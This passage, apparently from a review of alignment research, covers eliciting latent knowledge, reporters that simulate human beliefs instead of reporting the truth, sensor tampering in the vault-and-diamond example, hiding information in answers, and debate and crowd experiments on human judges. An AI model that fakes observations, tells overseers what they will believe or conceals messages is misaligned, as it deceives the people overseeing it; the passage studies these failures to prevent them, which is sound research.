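Christiano considered corrupted observations the more serious problem. The world affects HumanAnswer only through what people observe, and the tiny machines could hack the cameras or build a sham village for them to film. An AI that searches for plans with good-looking results is likely to find such plans, because a faked video can show better security than any real plan could provide.

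*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a simplified world in which the idealised human can be wrong. The human sees only the number of live cells in blocks of 10 million by 10 million, once every 100 million steps. They interpret these counts as still life, churning "soup" or gliders, which are small patterns that travel. A thick wall of still life protects a glider whose path stands for people thinking undisturbed. An adversary turns part of the wall into a soup that keeps its cell counts constant. The wall still looks intact to the human, but the soup can now change the glider's path.

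In this example, people label the training data after seeing how events turned out. To match their labels, the model has to learn the true rules of the grid, which are far more accurate than the human's rules. But it can use the true rules just to predict what people would observe, and then answer as they would.

Christiano considered several remedies. One relies on continuity. Among the AI's stories, a perfectly faked cat is close to slightly flawed fakes, in which the picture flickers. The map c sends all of these to a hacked camera, but c* sends the flawed fakes to a hacked camera and the perfect one to a real cat, so its answer jumps when the story barely changes. To penalise such jumps, a developer could take changes that people can describe, such as turning the camera slightly to the left, and require that

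c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Here t is the change, f′ applies it to the AI's story, and f applies it to the human's. The equation means that changing a story and then translating it gives the same result as translating it and then changing it.

f′ is hard to learn, because the obvious way to find out what a change looks like inside the AI's world-model is to go through c*. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* also points out that if the change is simply the passage of time, a map that sends every story to an empty grid satisfies the condition, since an empty grid stays empty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) adds that the AI's internal states may not vary smoothly with the world. For example, if the AI stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the sentence but may correspond to a large change in the world.

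Another remedy is to have AI helpers set up increasingly ingenious sensors. Copying human inference would then mean modelling all those sensors, which might take more bits than translating honestly. But people who don't understand a sensor must ask an AI what the readings mean, which raises the original problem again. Even very smart helpers might also only be able to build smaller and smaller cameras. Christiano guessed that the approach would either work completely, because nobody could fool the sensors, or give honesty only a modest advantage. It also seemed odd to him to build sensors to discover information the model already has.

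People might be able to read and check at least part of c, since it leads to concepts they understand. Alternatively, training could treat both world-models as partial descriptions of the same underlying reality and translate through that reality instead of through the video. Christiano didn't know how to turn either idea into an algorithm.

He also noticed that HumanAnswer gives uncertain answers because it spreads its probability over every human story that fits the video, while the AI may have information that settles which story is true. Penalising uncertainty could therefore favour the intended answer. But the penalty would give an even bigger advantage to a model that gives whichever answer it predicts people will rate most highly after seeing the video. Such a model is about as simple as HumanAnswer, and its answers don't have to be true.

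### The vault and the diamond

In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Its predictor receives the start of a video and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. Its reporter uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake can look just as good to them as one that stops the thief.

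The predictor and the human in this example both reason with a Bayes net, a network of possible facts linked by arrows that show which facts depend on which. A direct translator works out each fact in the human's network from facts in the predictor's. To find the diamond, it might search the predictor's record of what is at each point in space. A human simulator takes only the plan and the predicted video from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them. In Christiano's earlier notation, the direct translator uses c and the human simulator uses c*.

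The researchers play a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would produce a reporter that gives clearly wrong answers even though it has the information to answer correctly. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely. They set this standard because they fear a strategy that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards and leave too little time to find another. Their counterexamples therefore show that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, which is much weaker than showing that it would fail in practice.

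### An operator who knows what happened

The builder first tries to improve the labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. The operator's label is correct, so a reporter that copies the observer now does worse than an honest one.

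The breaker responds with a reporter that does the best possible inference within human concepts. It checks for all one hundred weaknesses, finds number 9 and matches the operator's label. It gets a training question wrong only when the predictor has failed to detect something the operator noticed, and the direct translator gets those questions wrong too. So no example in the training set favours the direct translator.

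This reporter gives the idealised human's answer, or comes as close to it as its computing power allows. The operator's labels push training away from an ordinary observer's oversights and towards the idealised human, but no further. Later, the AI may find an attack that corrupts the computer's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about. The direct translator would report the attack, but the reporter that reasons within human concepts would not.

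### Extending human concepts

If the problem is that people can't conceive of some things, AI assistants could help them learn more by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and explaining the results. Operators could then carry out and label more sophisticated attacks. Christiano and colleagues assume that these assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope.

The researchers' counterexample is that training a network to predict well may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science that people can follow. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could take far less computation to train than a model that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The researchers want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training an AI without any safeguards, because otherwise developers would have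 a reason to skip it. Within that budget, the predictor may know things that people haven't had time to learn. A reporter that reasons as well as possible with the concepts people have learned by then passes training but misses attacks that depend on what they haven't learned.

Imitative generalisation is an attempt to close this gap. The developer searches for the change to the human's world-model that would let people make the best predictions with AI help, instead of waiting for people to make discoveries. People then adopt that change and use it to label the data. Ideally, they gain the predictor's information about transistors and keep their ordinary ideas of diamonds and robbers.

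However, the world-model that predicts best may not contain anything recognisable as a diamond or a robber. People could then use it to predict the video, but not to say whether the diamond is in the room. The researchers compare this to aliens handing us the code of a simulation we live in. If people could watch the code run, they might work out which parts correspond to everyday things, perhaps in a few years, and the right match might seem obvious once found. But nobody has described how to recognise the right match for an arbitrary world-model, and a naive search could produce a human simulator again.

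The mismatch might arise because an AI predicts society from principles that never mention individual people. The researchers consider a mismatch between everyday objects and fundamental physics unlikely. They worry most about messy differences, where people would not even recognise the AI's concepts as abstractions. Large language models already contain some computations that researchers can recognise and many that they can't.

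### Penalising the human simulator

Because a human simulator and a direct translator can fit the same labels, Christiano and colleagues also consider penalties on how a reporter works. A penalty on complexity could favour the translator, which needs only a definition for each concept, while the simulator needs the whole human world-model. But those definitions can grow longer as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, while the simulator's size depends only on the human. The translator may therefore end up more complex, as in the Game of Life.

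A penalty on computation time could favour the honest translator, which can look an answer up, over the human simulator, which has to reason like a person to answer even one question. But if the predictor's network has 10 trillion nodes and the answer depends on many of them, the lookup may be slower than the reasoning. The researchers were more hopeful about this approach because a cleverly chosen training set might contain problems that are hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Encrypted messages, for instance, wouldn't work because they could be too hard for both.

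One variant rewards reporters for relying on early stages of the predictor's computation, on the assumption that the predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes what the camera shows. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the camera is rigged, it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, before it has computed whether the robber will take it. A reporter rewarded for using early stages would then answer "safe" even if the diamond is stolen.

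The report also proposes checking for inconsistencies between answers to many inputs, and supports this with a calculation. In its example, a robber will take the diamond unless the AI prevents it. Under an average plan, the AI has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a separate 1% chance of tampering with the camera to hide the theft, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time.

Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor knows that this can corrupt the camera, and gives tampering a 49% chance under these plans. People see no significance in it and still say 1%. The predictor now expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. The two reporters describe these cases differently:

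| Under these plans | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | about 25% | 49% |
| Diamond really safe | about 25% | 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |
| Both, as reported | well under 1% | about 0.5% |

Whenever the diamond looks safe, the human simulator attributes this to either tampering or a successful defence, as a person would. The two seem equally likely, and either is enough to explain it, so the simulator almost never reports both. The two events are independent in the predictor's world-model, but the simulator's answers make them look like alternatives, a pattern that a developer could penalise.

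The breaker replies with a reporter that starts as a human simulator, looks for such suspicious patterns and adjusts its answers until they disappear. To do this, it has to know in which direction people are wrong. Learning this by running the full predictor many times could take more computation than answering honestly. But a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal enough of the errors, and running it would take comparatively little computation if the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human's model. The researchers called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

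If they had to deal with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any reporter mentioned tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm people wouldn't have raised is probably not simulating people. This approach needs only one honest reporter, but none of the penalties guarantees one.

### The 2022 prizes

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that could handle every counterexample the centre had described so far. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge". Proposals had to work even if no later action would ever reveal tampering, and even if undetectable tampering had nothing in common, in human terms, with the detectable kind. The centre suspected that better data would not be enough, and that the loss would have to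 depend on a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize for an idea that was new to the centre and especially promising or hard to break. Several submissions contained perspectives or tricks that the judges hadn't seen, but most explored approaches the centre had already considered.

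One group of proposals comes close to training on idealised answers. In these proposals, H(1) is an ordinary judge, H(2) is a more careful one, and so on until the judgements become correct. A developer trains a model on H(1) to H(N) and hopes it will extrapolate to the truth. The model may instead learn to judge like H(M), who is more careful than any judge in the training set but still misses some kinds of tampering. The developer could label every judgement with its judge's number, so that the model has to learn how judges improve, and then ask the model for the verdict of a judge with an enormous number. But the simplest way to fit such data may be to predict what the labelling process would produce for each number, and no real process ever produces labels with a number that large.

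Many entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. A reporter could hide information for the second AI in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. Restricting the format of answers and checking their consistency make this harder, but usually leave some details that people can't verify.

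Others suggested training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, so that honesty learned early would need only small updates. This fails if the predictor adopts a completely new way of representing the world, such as tracking gliders instead of cells in the Game of Life. The reporter then needs a whole new translation, and simulating people may be simpler than learning it.

### True under the wrong interpretation

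A critic who approached the problem from logic argued that even a guarantee against human simulators wouldn't be enough. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to each term. Training a translator on people's answers amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's internal states that makes those answers true. The search won't necessarily find the interpretation people intend. It might match "diamond" with the predictor's representation of eggs if that makes more of the answers true.

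More data would rule out most accidental matches of this sort. The critic's harder case is a reporter that works out what the labeller would say and then constructs an interpretation under which that answer is true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true. The reporter's answers are always true under its own interpretation, but they are the same ones a human simulator would give.

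The objection is close to Kripke's puzzle about "plus" and "quus", in which a person's past answers fit more than one meaning. It shows that "translate honestly" is too weak an instruction unless someone can say which translation is right, though it adds no wrong answers beyond those the human simulator already gives. Christiano and colleagues see a similar danger when translation is more complex than the predictor itself, because a reporter can then easily "make up" the structure that its examiners are looking for.

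The critic proposed training a reporter on the work of experts in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find out what the parts of a network compute. The experts could also follow each concept from its first appearance during training, when the network is still simple enough to understand. The critic admitted that the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

### Where the problem stands

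In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to a solution or understand what makes the problem difficult. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change their picture of the problem.

The researchers were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. A direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's facts are. If the predictor strongly links "the diamond is there after 10 minutes" with "the diamond is there after 11 minutes", the honest answers to both questions will usually match. A human simulator instead searches for a story that makes its answers fit together. A training method that could distinguish these reasons might favour the direct translator, but the researchers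 couldn't yet define "reason" precisely.

The Alignment Research Center's later work seems to develop this idea. The centre described formalising the presumption of independence, roughly the habit of treating quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise, as an open problem central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge. It has since tried to explain how networks behave with something like the rigour of a mathematical proof. According to the centre's description of its work, which the Longterm Wiki copied in April 2026, it now aims to outperform random sampling, which means learning more about a network's outputs from its structure than from running it on many random inputs. The centre considers this the most promising approach to the agenda it set out in 2021.

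A researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote that in 2025 the centre was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since they first interned there in 2022. The centre also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on certain mathematical estimation problems. These results concern a tool that might one day help distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. As of October 2026, the centre does not appear to have announced a training strategy that holds up against the centre's own counterexamples.

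## Bringing real answers closer to the ideal: time, numbers, help and debate

A developer who can't directly train an AI to give the idealised human answer can still try to bring the labels closer to it. Labellers could take longer, pool their answers, work with an AI assistant, or listen to two AI systems argue. Researchers have tested versions of all four on people, with mixed results.

The experiments compare people's answers with the facts, not with what a perfect reasoner would have said from the same evidence. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether people reasoned better or just learned more. Better reasoning brings their answers closer to the idealised answer, while extra information can make them more accurate than it.

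### More time

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to train models to predict the answer a person would give after careful thought. If each careful answer takes five hours of fact-checking, collecting millions of them is impractical. A guess takes seconds and often helps predict what the person would conclude later, so the researchers planned to combine many quick answers with a few slow ones.

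Volunteers recruited online did two tasks. In one, they judged whether one quantity was smaller than another (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) without looking anything up. In the other, they judged whether a political statement was true, and could search the web. They gave every answer as a probability. On the estimation task, they gave a first answer within 15 seconds, had another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. For the political statements, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The dataset contained about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people.

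The models had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question. The score was the mean squared error, the average of the squared gap between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower is better. These are some of the results when the training data included all the available slow answers:

| Method | Estimation | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
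| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Predict the true answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average answer to true statements, or to false ones | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The regression was the best of the real methods, and it still did fairly well (0.114 and 0.127) when the researchers hid 97% of the slow answers. But it didn't use the identity of the person answering or the text of the question. It only extrapolated from other people's answers to the same question, so it would be useless for a question nobody had answered yet.

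The last two methods use the correct answers, so they are not real competitors, but they show how far a careful person's answer can be from the truth. Stating the truth with full confidence predicted people's answers worse than saying 50% every time. Most of that gap came from confidence, since people hedge. A method that used the correct answers but hedged as people do scored much better.

Evans and colleagues were disappointed with their dataset and thought it unlikely to be a good testing ground. Differences between people were hard to tell apart from noise, and with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models couldn't learn from the wording which questions people would find hard. Today's language models would probably do better at this. But slow answers were also more accurate than quick ones by less than the researchers had hoped, and a better model wouldn't change that. Some questions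 were so counter-intuitive that people's average error was worse than if everyone had said 50%, which means many people were confidently wrong.

A few minutes is not much deliberation, so the study doesn't show how people would answer after a week's thought. More time produces the idealised answer only if further thought removes people's mistakes, and it may not stop them neglecting base rates.

### More people

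Suppose five labellers answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

With 25 such labellers, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if 80% of people share a misconception about a question, each labeller has only a 20% chance of being right, and the same calculation gives a 94% chance that the majority of five is wrong. Adding labellers increases that chance. As the crowd grows, its accuracy across questions approaches the share on which more than half of people are right, and adding more labellers cannot raise it above that share.

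A plain majority also counts careless labellers as much as careful ones. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating each labeller's error rates when nobody has an answer key. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Measure how often each labeller says yes when the guess is no, and no when the guess is yes.
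3. Recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to labellers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

The weights can be large. If yes and no start out equally likely, an answer from a labeller who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, and one from a labeller who is right 60% of the time shifts them by a factor of 1.5. Five of the weaker labellers who agree shift the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the stronger labeller can overrule all five.

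The method assumes that labellers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. If four out of five warehouse guards neglect the base rate in the same way, their agreement looks like reliability, and the method gives the fifth guard, who reasons correctly, a high error rate. A solution in which every answer is reversed, and nearly everyone is nearly always wrong, also fits the data equally well. Starting from the majority vote steers the method away from this solution, on the assumption that people are right more often than not. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same kind of ambiguity for preferences, which also takes an assumption about people to resolve.

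Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, describe a method that can find the right answer when only a minority knows it. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a very high share of yes answers. The actual share is lower, so no is the "surprisingly popular" answer.

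Weighting votes by confidence would not have helped, because the two camps were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues prove that this method can fail even when everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions with opposite right answers on which perfect reasoners would cast the same votes with the same confidence, two-thirds saying yes and one-third no. The questions can be distinguished only by how the voters predict others will vote.

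They tested the method on 490 items, which included state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items where they also asked about confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote. The gain was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so could rarely overturn the majority. In the art test, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority of the panel got such a work right only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once per person.

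In theory, the method always picks the answer best supported by the panel's combined evidence, which is the idealised answer of someone who knew everything the panel knew. The proof assumes that everyone reasons perfectly from a shared prior and knows how votes would fall if each answer were true. Outside those conditions, the result depends on whether the people who are right also understand the others' mistake. Suppose 80% of labellers wrongly say that a ringing alarm means a break-in, and expect 95% of people to agree. If the other 20% know how common the mistake is and predict that 85% will say yes, the average prediction is 93%. The actual 80% is lower than that, so the method correctly picks no. If they instead think the answer is obvious and predict that only 10% will say yes, the average prediction is 78%. The actual 80% is higher than that, so the method wrongly picks yes.

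### Help from an AI

Iterated amplification, which Christiano hoped to combine with his two-head method, gives a person help and then trains an AI to reproduce the result:

1. A person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of an AI answer the easier questions, and the person combines their replies into an answer. This is the amplification step.
3. The developer trains the AI to give that answer directly, without the person or the splitting. This is called distillation.
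4. The person takes on harder questions with copies of the improved AI, and the cycle repeats.

At the warehouse, the person might ask how often break-ins happen, how often the alarm rings on each kind of night, and what 95 divided by 590 is. No single question requires an understanding of base rates, but together the answers give the idealised 16%. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a page by Ought, the research organisation that ran the 2018 study with Evans, explains that in the early rounds distillation amounts to the same task, predicting the slow judgement of a person who has thought about it. So the trained AI still predicts a human's answer, though the human is much better equipped.

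Amplification reaches the idealised answer if every inference breaks down into steps that people and their assistants get right, and if distillation copies the results faithfully. But if an answer depends on 20 steps, each right 99% of the time, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. Even if everything works, assistants that explain things to people may not keep up with what a trained network has learned, as Christiano and colleagues argued in their report on eliciting latent knowledge.

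Experiments on people have tested much simpler kinds of help. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman's data and found that, on the factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. The gain may have come largely from people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's reply when they didn't, which works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

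Recchia and colleagues then recruited 192 people and chose questions about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language, because few participants would have any expertise in them. Each person answered four questions with two options each, first alone and then after a conversation with the model. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

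People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation, significantly below the model's 75%. They would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. A perfect reasoner who knew the model's record would have scored at least 75% by overruling it only when more than 75% sure of a different answer. The participants hadn't been told the exact figure, but the shortfall suggests they misused the evidence they had.

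Half of them also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer. The arguments made no significant difference to their overall improvement. In an exploratory analysis, people who read them did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer in general, which lowers accuracy when the model is right. In a second study, people checked a model's long answers by searching the web, some with the model's guidance on how to do it. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

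### Two AIs and a judge

Reading one argument for each side is close to the simplest form of debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question and can attack each other's arguments over several rounds. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, which training then rewards. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best way to win.

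On the night the alarm rings, for instance, one system might argue that a break-in is 95% likely because the alarm is 95% accurate. The other might reply that most alarms are false because break-ins are so rare. The judge only has to see that this reply is correct, not think of the base rate themselves. A debater might also mention the storm, which would give the judge new evidence as well as better reasoning.

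Early tests with human judges gave mixed results. According to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than "consultancy" when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

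In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people who began with mainstream beliefs about the disease, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, and it tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right.

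Carro and colleagues ran the larger and more recent experiment, with 507 people and ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know well. About half began with a false belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Participants chose between two narrower statements about the topic, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers also tried several ways of combining judges.

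| Procedure | Right before | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 57.1% |

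After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, debate with a single judge and the two kinds of vote showed significant gains. The discussions added no measurable gain beyond the debate itself. Voting added less than the table suggests. A majority vote was only about one point better than individual judges in the same pool, who were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, as one would expect when judges share errors.

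A result of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges who read debates started ten points below the consultancy group and finished nine points above it, so much of their gain made up for a bad start. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because the consultant is right only half the time by design. In Recchia's study, people would have been right 75% of the time by always believing the model. An experiment in which debate beats a consultant that is usually right would be better evidence of debate's value for training.

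Judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. The 27.6% who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time. Their error rate of one in four is far above the one in a billion that Christiano and colleagues had hoped for in confident judgements. These judges were strangers reading a few hundred words, and Christiano and colleagues had much more careful labelling in mind, but that extra care would have to eliminate nearly all the errors to reach the rate they hoped for.

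### When judges make the same mistakes

Rewarding a debater for winning during training gives it an incentive to learn what persuades judges, whether or not it is true. Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that whether debate works depends on human biases, and that researchers should study these biases in experiments with people instead of assuming that true arguments will win.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, have now run such an experiment. In debates about detective stories, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote some of one side's speeches to appeal to one of four known biases, such as the tendency to be impressed by length or by technical language. They did this for the right side as often as for the wrong one. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the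 rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose speeches were rewritten. The study was too small to confirm an effect for any single bias.

Only 88 people correctly identified which side had used the tricks. They chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for everyone else, so spotting the manipulation may protect a judge. Judges were also right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). But speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, and the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

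The figure of 8.6 points also needs some care. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges and put none of them off, so rhetoric that hadn't been screened this way would probably have less effect. But they also told their debaters which tricks to use, and a system trained over many thousands of debates could discover better ones.

As with labels, random errors by judges matter much less than systematic ones. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl and colleagues (2025) therefore make it one condition of their argument that a system trained by debate would be safe that judges make no large systematic errors. A model that simulates human judges decides the debates, so they need a limit on how far people's judgements stray from reality and another on how far the simulation strays from people's judgements. They don't know how low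 the first limit has to be, and they expect good human judgements to be among the hardest things to obtain. Their version of debate also requires that a true claim can be argued for step by step, which may exclude things that people or machines know only from long experience.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, looks for a form of debate that tolerates some systematic error. It starts from an ideal procedure that splits a question into an enormous tree of smaller ones and has people answer the ones at the bottom. Debate avoids going through the whole tree, because people only have to answer the few questions that the debaters' dispute comes down to. The post assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of the questions they might face, and that nobody knows which ones.

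One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may mark certain questions and replace people's answers to them with anything he likes. If R(x) = 1 means that Bob has marked question x, and μ is the probability distribution from which questions come, the limit on his marking is

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives whatever Bob does within this limit. Such an argument also survives people's real mistakes, because Bob could have imitated them.

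This is a demanding standard. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1%. Bob can then mark 10,000 of them, so an argument that rests on even three hundred particular answers always fails. Alice needs support from so many different sources that 10,000 wrong answers can't remove it. A reader of the post worried that this would rule out most specific claims. Questions about one night at one warehouse are a tiny share of all the questions people might face, so Bob could mark them all.

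The choice of μ also causes problems. If μ covers the questions people normally meet, a judge could answer 99% of them correctly and still be wrong in every debate, because skilled debaters may steer each dispute towards strange questions that fall almost entirely within the other 1%. If μ covers the questions that come up in debates, a developer can observe μ but still has to assume that people answer those questions well.

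Bob's list of marked questions would be too long to write down, so UK AISI suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it arises. This keeps the marking consistent, and a developer can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to work out a lot in advance, and the post has no full solution to that.

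Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions that have no answer key. The reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could check some of the answers. If that isn't possible, a developer could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work and then lower it a little, though the resulting value wouldn't measure how often people are wrong.

Juries are another possible defence. In a theoretical 2026 paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries might reduce the risk. As in a majority vote, a jury improves on its members only where their mistakes differ.

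Different arguments can share the same mistake, just as judges can. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, discusses research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. In the longer version of their argument, they say debate may fail on such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, a judge who hears five arguments for the same conclusion may not notice that all five depend on one faulty measurement.

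## Experiments on models trained with faulty labels

More time, more people, AI help and debate all leave some errors in the labels, including many that people share. A model trained on such labels may learn these errors, or it may avoid them by learning the rule the labellers were trying to follow. Researchers can test which happens by training a model on labels they know to be partly wrong and scoring it against the right answers.

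### Christiano's proposed test

In 2021, Christiano proposed such an experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. He imagined a language model that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. A developer wants it to answer questions in English about French sentences. The questions cover grammar, the meanings of words, and tone, such as whether the speaker is angry or sad. The developer trains the model on good answers about grammar and meaning while pretending that nobody can judge tone. Bilingual speakers then grade its answers about tone.

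Bad answers about tone could have several causes besides dishonesty. The model might not understand tone, so Christiano chose knowledge that it already uses to predict the next word, a task that requires some sense of tone. Questions about tone might also be harder than questions about grammar. To allow for that, he suggested scoring two models on the same category, with only one of them trained on examples from that category.

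The model might also detect the tone without having learned what sort of reply people want. Someone who speaks no French can still see that "en colère means 'angry'" doesn't answer a question about the author's mood. Christiano therefore wanted to reward plausible answers about tone, which would leave only models that answer truthfully and models that make up convincing answers. He guessed that the experiment would fail without this step. Overall, he put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

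He wanted only three to five categories, although networks usually generalise better from many, because the case that matters has only a few big jumps in difficulty. People answer some questions quickly and others after careful thought. On harder questions, only a very thorough analysis catches their mistakes, and they never get the hardest ones right.

His biggest worry about the design was that the model's training text already contains honest answers about French but few convincing bluffs. This could make honesty easier to learn than it will be for knowledge that no person has. A model that plays the video game StarCraft but has never read about it would be a cleaner test. He also expected models of that time to fail for more mundane reasons before they learned to say what people want to hear, so a failure would need some interpretation.

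A reader commenting on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%, expecting plausibility training to make answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct. The reader argued that answers could have any degree of inaccuracy between complete honesty and coherent bluffing and might still pass the checks. Christiano replied that staying coherent under more and more checks takes a lot of work, so few ways of answering would pass, and telling the truth might be the easiest of those to learn.

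### Misconceptions in the training text

Language models first learn to predict text from the web, which contains many wrong answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects including health, law and superstition. When GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, multiplied 1,241 by 123 and gave 14,812 instead of 152,643, it had not learned multiplication well enough. A model that says cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis could instead be repeating a misconception it learned from its training text. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods and expected larger models to produce more of them.

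TruthfulQA found that larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

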